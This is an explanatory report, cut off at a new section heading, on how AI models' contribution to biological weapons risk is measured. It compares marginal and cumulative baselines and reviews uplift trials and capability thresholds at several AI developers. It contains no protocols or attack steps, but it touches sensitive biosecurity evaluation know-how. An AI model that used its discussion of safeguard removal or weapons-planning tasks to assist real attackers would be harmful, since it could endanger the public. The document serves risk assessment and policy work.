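# Marginal and cumulative accounting of AI models' contribution to biological risk

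## What marginal and cumulative risk mean for AI and biological weapons

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer hard questions in biology. Most people who ask them are students, doctors or researchers, but a few might want to start an epidemic, so developers test how much new models could help such a person. The results depend on what a model is compared with. A new model's *marginal risk* is the risk it adds beyond that of the models people can already use. The *cumulative contribution* of AI is the risk that all the models together have added, compared with a world without them. Marginal risk can be close to zero at every release while the cumulative contribution keeps growing.

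The AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, three weeks after it launched Claude Mythos 5.1. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which sets out the model's pre-release tests, reports that it "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 on chemical and biological evaluations. But according to the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, that model could already meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon, a level of ability that Anthropic labels CB-1. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as CB-1 too. The difference between the two models was small, but both could give more help than any chatbot could in 2021, when a novice with the same intentions had to rely on search engines and textbooks.

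OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, shows the same pattern in numbers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an independent evaluation, gives the model about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Its predecessor scored about three points lower, and human experts score 21.6%. SecureBio saw no distinct step change in biological ability. OpenAI rates the model "High" for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). As of May 2025, that rating meant a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021, according to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The model is therefore only slightly better than its predecessor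 on the virology test but, on OpenAI's own scale, adds seriously to what a novice had five years ago.

Some releases have been larger steps. Anthropic found it much harder than before to judge that Claude Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, fell short of the next level, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The puzzle still arises when some steps are large, as long as enough of them are small that nobody adds them up.

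### How a language model could help, and what it cannot supply

Most of the relevant knowledge was public before chatbots existed, which raises the question of what a chatbot adds. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that online material is contradictory and often misleading, and that a web page cannot answer questions when someone gets stuck on an unfamiliar procedure. A good enough model could identify the reliable sources, combine them into a plan, and suggest why an experiment failed. It may also pass on some tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratory workers learn from one another and seldom write down.

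A model does not supply materials, a laboratory, practical skill or the intent to kill. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that information alone may not be enough to get a novice past the practical obstacles. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the American policy research institute RAND, concludes that models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon, but others suspect that information was never the main barrier. Even much better advice would change the risk only a little if nearly all attempts would fail for lack of materials or laboratory skill, but it would change the risk a great deal if they would fail for lack of advice.

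Even a small change deserves attention in this field, because a virus can spread far beyond the place where someone releases it.

### The terms, with an invented example

*Uplift* is the increase in a person's ability to do a task due to a given tool; the task of concern is biological work that could cause mass harm. To measure uplift one needs a *baseline*, the situation with which one compares the model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a ratio,

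U = HAI / H,

where H is how well people do with conventional tools alone and HAI is how well they do when they also have the model. A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 5 means that people do five times as well. If they could do nothing at all unaided, H is zero and U becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given somebody a wholly new ability.

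A ratio is convenient for comparing experiments, but it doesn't show how high the success rates are. U is 5 whether the success rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 or from 10% to 50%. For risk, it is safer to report the difference between the two rates. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% increase in deaths from shark attacks.

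Risk depends on more than uplift. It also depends on how many people try, what they try, and who might stop them. Write R(S) for the chance of a deliberate biological catastrophe in a year, in today's world, if people have access to the set of models S. Then for a new model *m*:

- marginal risk = R(S and *m*) − R(S)
- cumulative contribution of AI = R(S and *m*) − R(no modern AI models)
- total risk = R(S and *m*), whatever its causes

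As a made-up example, suppose the total risk this year is 152 in a million. Without the newest model it would be 150, and without any modern AI model it would be 120. If the newest model were the only one, the risk would be 148.

| Count | Subtraction | Chances in a million per year |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk of the newest model | 152 − 150 | 2 |
| The newest model as if it were the only one | 148 − 120 | 28 |
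| Cumulative contribution of all AI models | 152 − 120 | 32 |
| Total risk | none | 152 |

The developer can report 2. A critic who asks how much this model would help people who had only the internet gets 28, and someone who asks what effect AI has had on the world gets 32. All three answers are correct. The 2 is much smaller than the 28 because, even without the newest model, the older ones would give most of the same help.

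A before-and-after comparison would give yet another figure. If the risk was 100 in 2021 and is 152 today, the difference is 52, but AI did not cause all of it, because in the example the risk would have reached 120 without any AI. One real cause other than AI, which Anthropic mentions, is that cheaper and more standardised biotechnology has lowered some of the material barriers that used to protect people. The cumulative contribution compares today's world with the same world without the models. Nobody can observe that second world, so its risk has to be estimated.

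Developers prefer the marginal count partly because marginal risk is generally easier to measure than the total, as *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, observes. A developer can get some idea of the 2 by running two models through the same tests. To estimate the 152, it would need to know how many people are trying to cause a catastrophe and how often they would succeed.

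The terms "absolute" and "marginal" do not have settled meanings, so readers of company documents need to check how each is used. Companies use "absolute risk" for the level of risk itself, as opposed to a difference from other developers' models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* uses it to mean the total amount of risk, which is 152 in the example, but a company that writes about the absolute risk of its own model could easily mean something nearer to 28. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), "marginal" refers to what the use of language models adds to a world without them, which is much closer to the cumulative contribution. The plain term "marginal risk" is best kept for a comparison with a world that includes the other models already available, and any other baseline should be named.

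All these numbers depend on what people can get out of the models. *Safeguards* are measures that keep a model from giving dangerous help or prevent theft of its weights, the numerical parameters that encode what it has learned. They complicate the comparison in the opening case. Anthropic gives only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1, and offers the public the same model with stricter biological safeguards under the name Claude Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 also has strict biological safeguards. The models therefore differed "only modestly" in what they can do, and how much of that would reach a malicious user depends on how well the safeguards hold. SecureBio's 61% also measures what the model can do, because it leaves out the questions that the model refused to answer.

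An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download. Users can remove its safeguards. The developer cannot recall the copies, so the model becomes a permanent part of the baseline for everything that comes later.

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. CB-1 and OpenAI's "High" are examples. Thresholds are coarse, so successive models can improve steadily between two of them without any change of label. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family, from the flagship to the cheapest, as High in biology, and GPT-6.2 Astra received the same rating about four months later.

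### Where marginal risk entered AI policy

The term "marginal risk" came out of a dispute about open-weight models. In 2023, researchers reported that such a model could produce accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Other researchers pointed out that the same information was on the internet. Both claims were correct, but the two groups drew opposite conclusions about whether developers should publish weights.

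A policy brief by Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others proposed asking what open models add relative to closed models or older technology, according to the summary in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). In February 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this into a six-step procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk that exists without open models and society's existing defences against it. The analyst then presents evidence of what open models add, assesses how easily new defences could deal with any added risk, and states the assumptions behind the analysis.

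When Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to seven published studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. The one on biosecurity lacked both an account of the existing risk and evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues noted that an incomplete study could still be correct, but could not show on its own that open models had increased the risk to society. They also cited two studies from early 2024 in which access to a language model gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. But in later trials that Anthropic described in 2025, people with its newer models wrote markedly better plans than people with only the internet.

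Some readers took "marginal" to mean "small". Kapoor and colleagues replied that they meant "compared with" and were not claiming that the risk was low. Their own worked examples support this, since they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for the automated search for software flaws but considerable for faked sexual images of real people. They did not offer the procedure as a rule for deciding whether to release a model, because it has no way to weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

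The US government took up the idea within months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had asked for a report on open weights, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, wrote it. Many commenters, including Meta and Microsoft, urged the agency to consider marginal risk. The NTIA agreed, and its July 2024 report counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than with other technology such as search engines. It also had to come from future models "over and above" those whose weights were already public.

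That last condition went further than the central question in Kapoor and colleagues' paper, which mainly compared open models with closed ones and with the internet, though it allowed for other baselines. NTIA compared each new open model with previous ones, a comparison that can find only a small increase in risk each time. The conditions also excluded any danger that open and closed models raise equally. This was reasonable for a report about open weights, but it would leave out most of the subject in an account of how AI has affected biological risk.

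NTIA saw part of the difficulty, warning that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one. Its report also called measuring marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult", according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). The agency recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them for now, according to its fact sheet (NTIA, 2024).

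The term "marginal risk" has since spread from open models to releases in general, and so has concern about it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let the total risk from AI grow exponentially. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares the situation to a frog in slowly heating water. A plainer name is *risk creep*, a rise in total risk through steps that were each judged acceptable on their own. It is hard to say how much of this has happened, partly because measurements are missing. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models.

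Does marginal reasoning underestimate how much AI has added to the risk of a biological catastrophe? How do the estimates, and the decisions based on them, change if the baseline is the world before 2022, when hardly anyone had access to a chatbot?

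## Choosing the baseline

In the invented example above, the same release could count for 2, 28 or 32 chances in a million. The useful figure depends on the decision at hand, so an analyst should identify that decision before choosing the baseline. Five baselines are common.

| The new model compared with | Question | Who needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The internet and textbooks, without AI | How much could this model help someone who has no other AI? | A developer deciding whether the model needs strong safeguards |
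| The tools of a fixed date | How much more help can people get now than they could then? | Governments and researchers who follow the trend |
| The developer's previous model | What did this update change? | Evaluators deciding how much to test again |
| A competitor's model | Can people already get this help elsewhere? | A developer deciding whether a safeguard still achieves anything |
| The best open-weight model | Does the model add to what nobody can take back? | Anyone deciding whether to publish a model's weights |

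A comparison with the internet and textbooks suits a capability threshold, because the result does not shrink when a rival releases a similar model. Anthropic's early safety levels worked this way. They called for stronger safeguards if a model substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse "compared to non-AI baselines" such as search engines, as quoted in *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025). The result is misleading if it is read as the effect of releasing the model. In the example it is 28, but withholding the model would reduce the risk by only 2. The comparison has also become harder to set up, because search engines now put AI-written answers above their links, so "the internet" has to mean the internet without AI. Loose wording can also let AI into the baseline. Amazon's 2025 policy compared its models with "publicly available research or existing tools", and *Assessing Risk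 Relative to Competitors* points out that those tools might include other models.

The baseline can also be fixed at a particular date. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, and as of May 2025 Anthropic used the online resources of 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum reasons that if the baseline moves as general resources improve, a new model may seem to add no more than the last one did, even as its abilities become dangerous. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, so a 2021 baseline contains no capable public chatbot, while a baseline of the best models of 2023 includes GPT-4. It is unclear whether "online resources of 2023" includes such models. The difference may be small for biology, since chatbots gave no significant advantage in the early-2024 studies mentioned above. A fixed date is a poor guide to what a single release adds, however,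 because any model much better than those of 2021 will look like a large addition, even if it only matches its rivals.

The developer's previous model is the cleanest baseline, because the same staff can run the same tests on both models. But their assessment of the new model then depends on their judgment of the old one, including any mistakes. The comparison can also mislead readers about what the public gains. For example, Opus 5.5 was nearly equal to Mythos 5.1, but only vetted users had direct access to Mythos 5.1. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* rejects this baseline outright for open-weight models, because a developer could justify every release by comparing it to its own last one.

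A company may compare its model with a competitor's to learn whether its own safeguards still protect anyone, since they may not if the rival already offers the same help without them. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a company arguing that they don't must show that the rival's model has passed the relevant capability threshold, that its safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing the company's own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Outsiders cannot see every safeguard a rival uses, and developers struggle to tell whether even their own models have passed a threshold. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them. The claim about total risk also assumes that attackers know the riskier model exists, can switch to it easily, and would gain nothing from using the two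 models together. This baseline is close to useless as a measure of danger, because the least careful company sets the standard for the rest.

The best open-weight model is easier to check, since anyone can download it and test it with its safeguards removed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats the added risk of an open release as minimal if the model only provides what is already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. It also warns that a comparison on release day cannot settle how much harm will follow, because users can later retrain the model and weaken its protections further. A closed model can add risk even if it is no more capable than the best open one, because an attacker who lacks the hardware or skill to run a large open model may still be able to use a closed one through a web browser.

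### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Chen and Alaga, 2025) sorts baselines by whether they include modern AI. A pre-AI baseline is a world without it, such as one with only the technology of 2023 or one with the internet but no AI. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available, and the best open-weight model will often serve as one. A competitor's model or the developer's own previous model qualifies as post-AI only if nothing riskier is available, since a weaker baseline would overstate what the new model adds.

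Chen and Alaga reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that the companies did not consistently specify which baseline they were using. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether a model said to give "no significant uplift" is weak or merely has strong rivals. A single policy can combine a fixed baseline with one that depends on what other developers do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, in mid-2025 Anthropic first assessed its models against a fixed 2023 baseline, but it could reconsider the safeguards it required if another developer went without them.

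Chen and Alaga worry about a shift towards post-AI baselines, under which each model may look safe while the risk from all of them together becomes unacceptable. Suppose every developer accepts any release that adds no more than 5 in a million to the risk, and twelve releases in a year add 4 in a million each. All twelve pass, and the risk rises by 48 in a million. Measured from the start of the year, the increase would have reached 8 in a million after two releases, which is over the limit. Risk accumulates this way only if the individual releases add to it, but a developer whose tests cannot detect an increase of 4 in a million will report the same result whether a release adds that much or nothing.

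Other industries also compare new systems with existing ones but seem to avoid this problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* mentions a principle in European transport regulation, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), under which a new system must not bring more risk than the state of the art. This can hold risk steady on the railways because a new train usually replaces an old one. People can go on using old AI models after a new one is released, so a similar rule for AI can let risk rise.

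Chen and Alaga recommend that developers state which baseline they use, be more open about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. A developer can name its baseline in one sentence, but reducing the aggregate risk is much harder because no developer controls it. A company that looks only at its own small addition also would not know when the aggregate risk had become unacceptably high.

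### Static and dynamic baselines

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes static baselines, which stay fixed at a chosen date, from dynamic ones, which change with whatever is available. This distinction is separate from the one between pre-AI and post-AI baselines. A static baseline can include AI, such as the best models of 2023, and a pre-AI baseline can be dynamic, such as the current internet without AI, which changes every year.

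Static baselines are clear and consistent, but the Forum warns that they could handicap a developer if others proceed with weaker safeguards. A company might spend six months on protections and lose its customers to a rival that had none, leaving the world no safer. The Forum also thinks companies might be unable to keep to a static standard without common rules across the industry or between countries. Dynamic baselines avoid the handicap but allow risk creep, and a single irresponsible release can shift the baseline for everyone. The Forum, whose members are the companies that would bear the handicap, leaves the choice open. It describes one approach in which developers promise to be at least as strict as the current norm and share enough about their safeguards for others to know what that norm is.

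The handicap is a good reason to hesitate before tying obligations to a static baseline, but a much weaker reason not to measure against one. A developer can publish how much its model adds to the tools available in 2021 and still consider its rivals when choosing safeguards.

### The case for the post-AI baseline

Another argument for post-AI baselines, which does not depend on competition, is that a decision should be judged by what it changes. If the developer in the invented example withholds its newest model, the risk falls from 152 to 150 in a million. The other 30 in a million that AI has added remain because the older models are still in use. Withholding the new model cannot undo that 30, so its size does not affect the argument. If an equally capable and equally accessible model were already out, withholding the new one would not reduce the risk at all, and doctors and researchers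 would lose a useful tool. It could even do harm if users went to a less protected model instead. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* raises concerns about the growing total, but accepts that comparing a model with other language models may be more useful than comparing it with the web when deciding whether to release it.

The forum post *Marginal Risk is BS* rejects marginal accounting as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems, and offers the analogy of a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance every month of causing a pandemic. But that laboratory would also be unacceptable under marginal accounting. If another laboratory already runs the same risk independently, adding this one raises the chance of at least one pandemic in a month from 1% to 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. A second source of advice often adds much less risk, because an attacker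 who already has one good adviser gains little from another that knows the same things.

Still, the argument applies only to the developer's own decision. A government deciding how much to spend on vaccines, or on screening orders for synthetic DNA, needs to know the total risk. A developer that reasons this way also has to count everything its decision changes. If a release directly adds 2 units of risk, and two rivals respond by relaxing their safeguards, which adds 3 units each, the decision raises the risk by 8 units.

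### Rewinding the world or removing AI

A baseline of "the world before 2022" could mean the world as it was then, including its laboratory prices and the quality of its public information, or today's world with only the AI removed. The figures below extend the invented example by adding the risk if today's AI had arrived in the world of 2021.

| Chances in a million per year | Without modern AI | With today's AI |
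|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology and public information of 2021 | 100 | 116 |
| Biotechnology and public information of 2026 | 120 | 152 |

Using the whole world at the earlier date as the baseline gives the before-and-after difference of 52, while using the later world with only AI removed gives AI's cumulative contribution of 32. Attributing all 52 to AI would overstate its contribution by more than 60%.

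Comparing with an earlier year can also understate AI's contribution. Suppose that better vaccines and stricter checks on DNA orders had brought the risk without AI down to 75 by 2026, and that AI had raised it to 107. A comparison with 2021 would show a rise of only 7, from 100 to 107, although AI had added 32. Because several causes changed between 2021 and 2026, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. Measuring AI's contribution requires changing only the AI.

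Even then, the answer depends on which conditions one holds fixed. In the table, the same AI adds 16 under the conditions of 2021 and 32 under those of 2026, because good advice helps more when someone can afford the materials. Today's risk would therefore be 32 lower without AI, but that is not AI's share of the rise since 2021. Keeping the AI but removing five years of progress in biotechnology and public information would lower the risk by 152 − 116 = 36. The two reductions add up to 68, more than the whole rise of 52, because 16 of the increase needs both causes and is counted twice. A report can give either number but should not present the two as separate parts of the total rise.

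A baseline without AI also has to specify which of AI's effects are removed. AI may have made some laboratory work cheaper, and it may have helped scientists develop vaccines. Removing AI entirely would remove both the harmful and the protective effects. A trial that only withholds chatbots from its control group leaves these effects in place, so its result is closer to the effect of access to a model than to AI's whole effect on the world.

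The two readings are easy to mix up because analysts use history to estimate the risk without AI. The baseline in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* removes only language models, but the method relies heavily on historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, which describe the world as it was when those events happened. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) similarly compares a world in which attackers make no significant use of AI with one in which all of them use it fully. There are plenty of fairly recent incidents of ordinary cybercrime, but biological attacks are so rare that an analyst may have to go back decades, to a time when the equipment and the available information were very different. It is probably safest to start from the historical rate, adjust it for everything other than AI that has changed since, and show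 that adjustment as a separate step so that readers can dispute it.

### Stating the baseline so that others can check it

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives an example of a limit on harm: its likelihood "must not increase by more than Y percentage points". Such a limit means nothing until someone says from what level to count. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for how developers report chemical and biological tests, which they drew up in consultation with 23 experts. It concerns the reporting and does not vouch for the tests themselves. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, offer a checklist for comparisons with human performance. For a biological baseline, a report needs at least the following:

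- The date. The internet and the set of available models both change within months, so a comparison with "existing tools" soon goes stale.
- The tools and time that people had. McCaslin and colleagues also ask who the participants were and how the testers motivated them. People who are rushed or poorly equipped do badly, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.
- The models in the baseline, by name and version, or a statement that there are none. Where a developer has no human comparison and uses another model instead, McCaslin and colleagues want it to justify the choice. They warn of a "ratcheting" effect, in which ever more capable comparison models obscure a worrying level of ability.
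- Whether safeguards were on or off, for every model in the comparison. A new model with its safeguards on will look harmless beside an open-weight model without any, even if the two are equally capable and someone soon finds a way around the safeguards. The report should say how hard the testers tried to find one.

A developer could report all of this in a few lines: "In November 2026 we tested our model with its safeguards off. We compared people who used it with two other groups with similar training. The first group had eight hours, textbooks and a search engine without AI answers. The second had the same, plus the most capable open-weight model then available, which we name below, also with its safeguards off." The first comparison measures the new model against a pre-AI baseline and the second against a post-AI baseline, and an outside evaluator would know how to repeat both.

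## Comparing people who have a model with people who have none

An *uplift trial* compares a model with a pre-AI baseline by giving the model to some people, withholding it from others, and seeing which group does better at a biological task. This is the closest thing to a direct measure of AI's cumulative contribution, although uplift is only one part of the risk. When participants get a single model, the result corresponds to the 28 in the invented example, which counts the newest model as if it were the only one. When they can choose among the leading models, the result is closer to the 32.

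Trials are slow and expensive, and few companies publish them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI companies, lists one trial at Anthropic and none at the other six. It leaves out a trial of GPT-4 that OpenAI published in early 2024.

### How an uplift trial works

The organisers first decide what kind of attacker they want to learn about, then recruit people with similar skills. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe how Amazon did this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Participants in the biological part had to have passed at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology or genetics, but people with a biology degree were not eligible.

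The control group works with the internet alone. The other group has the internet and the model, usually with its safeguards removed, since refusals would hide what the model can do. Both groups should get the same amount of time. Researchers can't ask participants to make a weapon, so they assign a substitute task, such as writing a plan or carrying out harmless laboratory procedures that call for similar skills.

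Specialists then mark the written plans, ideally without knowing who had the model. They award points for each correct step and may count critical failures, which are mistakes serious enough to ruin the whole attempt. The uplift ratio U is the average score of the group with the model divided by that of the control group. If the averages are 63% and 25%, U is about 2.5.

This ratio compares scores rather than chances of success. A plan that earned 63% of the points may still have almost no chance of working. The two averages come from Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4, in which the model made participants' plans much better. Every plan in both groups still contained critical failures, so by the graders' standard none of them would have worked.

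The control group's score also limits how high the ratio can go. With a control average of 25%, even perfect plans would give a ratio of only 4 (100/25). In the system card for Opus 4, Anthropic put the level of significant additional risk at a ratio of 5, which this trial could not have produced however good the model was. A report should therefore give both scores as well as the ratio.

### The first trials found little

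The early 2024 studies by RAND and OpenAI mentioned above were both uplift trials. RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, randomly assigning some to use only the internet and others to use the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. According to Gupta and colleagues, the viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, with 50 biology experts and 50 students, found small gains that could also have been due to chance.

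These results don't show that the models of 2023 were useless. A study of fifteen teams can detect only a large effect, and RAND's participants used public versions of the models, which refused some of their requests. OpenAI gave its participants a research version with fewer refusals.

### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic's trials are the most useful series for showing both counts, because the company tested successive models on much the same task. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) compiles the results. The last column below is an added calculation that divides each ratio by the one above it.

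| Participants had | Average score | Ratio to internet only | Ratio to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | – | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 | 1.49 |

The figures for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 both come from the May 2025 system card. Each group had eight to ten people, and Anthropic compared both models with the same control group. Dividing 2.53 by 1.70 therefore cancels out the control, and the resulting ratio of 1.49 is as reliable as such small groups allow.

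Sonnet 3.7's result is harder to compare with the others. Anthropic described two trials in the model's February 2025 system card. Outside participants scored 24% without the model and 50% with it, and Anthropic employees scored 27% and 57%. Both trials give a ratio of about 2.1. By May, Deloitte had updated its marking scheme, and the same model's ratio became 1.53. The May card does not specify which control group that figure is based on.

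Sonnet 3.7's original ratio of 2.1 is not comparable with Sonnet 4's 1.70, because the two were marked under different schemes, and comparing them would make the newer model look less helpful. The new scheme changed Sonnet 3.7's ratio by a factor of almost 1.4. Under that scheme the two models differ by a factor of only 1.11, so the difference between them could easily be an artefact.

The order of the rows can also mislead, because Anthropic released Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 together and nobody outside the company had Sonnet 4 first. Sonnet 3.7 was already available, and the step from it to Opus 4 is a factor of 2.53/1.53 = 1.65.

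Anthropic considered the risk acceptable up to a ratio of 2.8 between people using the model and people with only the internet. With the control group at 25%, a model would reach 2.8 if its users averaged 70%. Opus 4's users averaged 63%, with a reported margin of 13 points either way. This was too close to the threshold to rule out a dangerous level of ability, so Anthropic gave Opus 4 stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Sonnet 4, at 1.70, kept the lighter protections. If Anthropic had applied the same threshold to the comparison with the previous model, Opus 4 would have been well below it, at 1.65.

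In the February 2025 trials, Sonnet 3.7 performed about as well as its predecessor, an updated Claude Sonnet 3.5. Comparing the two models would have shown almost no uplift from the new release, even though people with Sonnet 3.7 scored twice as high as people with only the internet.

The series ends with Opus 4. In its column for Claude Opus 4.6, the *Risk Report* repeats Opus 4's results (63% and 2.53), with a note that Anthropic did not run the trial for the newer model. Any model at least as capable as Opus 4 gets ASL-3 safeguards anyway, so Anthropic keeps the expensive trials for weaker models, for which the result could decide which safeguards apply. This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but it means that Anthropic stopped measuring the total on this task just as the total came close to the threshold, and the ratio for Opus 4.6 is unknown.

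### Later trials with trained biologists

Anthropic tested its stronger models with harder tasks and better-qualified participants. In one trial, biologists with PhD-level training wrote a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to work with. The November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives ratios of 1.32 for Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5.

Each of these trials had its own control group. Participants had two days in the Opus 4 trial and four in the Opus 4.5 trial, and the extra time also helped the people without a model. People with Opus 4 scored 0.498, and people with Opus 4.5 scored 0.668, which is 1.34 times as high. These scores were 1.82 and 1.97 times those of their control groups, which puts the control averages at about 0.27 and 0.34. Measured relative to the control groups, the improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 is only 1.97/1.82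 = 1.08 times. Most of the apparent improvement may have come from the two extra days.

Users of Opus 4.6 averaged 0.52 in a three-day trial, an apparent decline. Anthropic warns in the model's system card that the different time limits may explain some of the gap.

Anthropic also changed the threshold in the same card. It had previously said that an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 would be an important sign of growing ability. After consulting experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8. Two months later, in April 2026, Anthropic reported that people who used Claude Mythos Preview, an early model in the Mythos line, averaged 4.3 critical failures. This result would have met the old threshold but was well short of the new one. The change was reasonable, since even one critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. But readers who follow the total over several years need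 to see each result against both thresholds, because a changing threshold can hide risk creep as easily as a changing baseline can.

The Mythos Preview trial had six people in the control group, ten with Opus 4.6 and twelve with Mythos Preview. The people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the control group. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the task five times without a human participant, and these attempts averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the trained biologists who used it. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend such an "AI alone" condition in every trial because it shows whether people improve on the model's answer or just pass it on. The biologists in this trial seem to have added little. If so, their training may matter less than expected for writing a protocol, though it would still matter a great deal for carrying one out.

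A trial of creative biology measured both the cumulative gain from having a model and the marginal gain from the latest release. Twenty molecular biologists with PhDs had up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows. According to Anthropic, those with a model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, but there was no significant difference between users of Opus 4.5 and users of Opus 4.6. Any gain from the newer release was too small to detect in groups of this size. Expert graders did not broadly judge any single plan to be both creative and likely to succeed.

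Some exercises called uplift trials have no control group. In one for Mythos Preview, ten biologists, all with access to the model, wrote plans for a catastrophic scenario. Graders found the results similar to those of earlier models. Such an exercise can show whether people with the model produce dangerous plans, but not how much the model contributed to them.

### Amazon's three-group trial

Amazon's trial, which tested a frontier model before its release, was much larger. It produced usable plans from 527 participants, about 140 of them in biology. Gupta and colleagues divided the participants in each domain into three groups. The first group wrote a plan without the model on one day and revised it with the model the next. The second only wrote a plan without the model. The third had the model from the start.

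Comparing the third group's plans with everyone else's first-day plans shows how much the model helps people write a plan from scratch. Comparing the two versions of the first group's plans shows how much it helps people improve a plan they already have. Between four and six experts scored each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model.

Amazon counted an uplift as material only if it was statistically significant in both comparisons and at least a tenth of the scale.

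| Domain | Participants (revised with the model / never had it / had it from the start) | Material uplift | Model's instructions rated expert-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45 / 47 / 45 | No | 69% |
| Biological | 45 / 45 / 49 | No | 19% |
| Radiological | 43 / 42 / 35 | Yes | 68% |
| Nuclear | 45 / 44 / 46 | No | 26% |

Amazon added protections against radiological misuse before release and reported that the model no longer met the criteria when retested.

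The biological result looks reassuring, and the trial was much better able to detect an effect than Anthropic's groups of eight to ten. But "no material uplift" is a narrower finding than "no uplift". A model that greatly helped people start from nothing but did little for those who already had a plan would not meet the trial's test for material uplift. Gupta and colleagues also applied the Bonferroni correction, which raises the standard of evidence when a study tests many measures at once. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this can hide real risks. They want researchers to report both corrected and uncorrected results, and to accompany a null result with an equivalence test that checks whether the data can rule out an uplift of a stated size.

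The revision comparison, by contrast, should have been biased in the model's favor. The people who revised their plans with the model also had a second day to think, and nobody revised a plan without the model. Any improvement on the second day therefore mixes the model's help with the effect of extra time. This bias makes the null result in biology somewhat more convincing.

It is unclear why Anthropic found a large effect where Amazon did not. The models and participants were different. Amazon also told people which agent and target to plan for, so the model could not help them choose. The scoring may explain much of the difference. Anthropic's graders gave points for individual steps, while several of Amazon's measures were estimates of the chance that a step or a whole plan would succeed. A model can fill many gaps in a plan and still leave one that would stop it from working.

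### From paper to the laboratory

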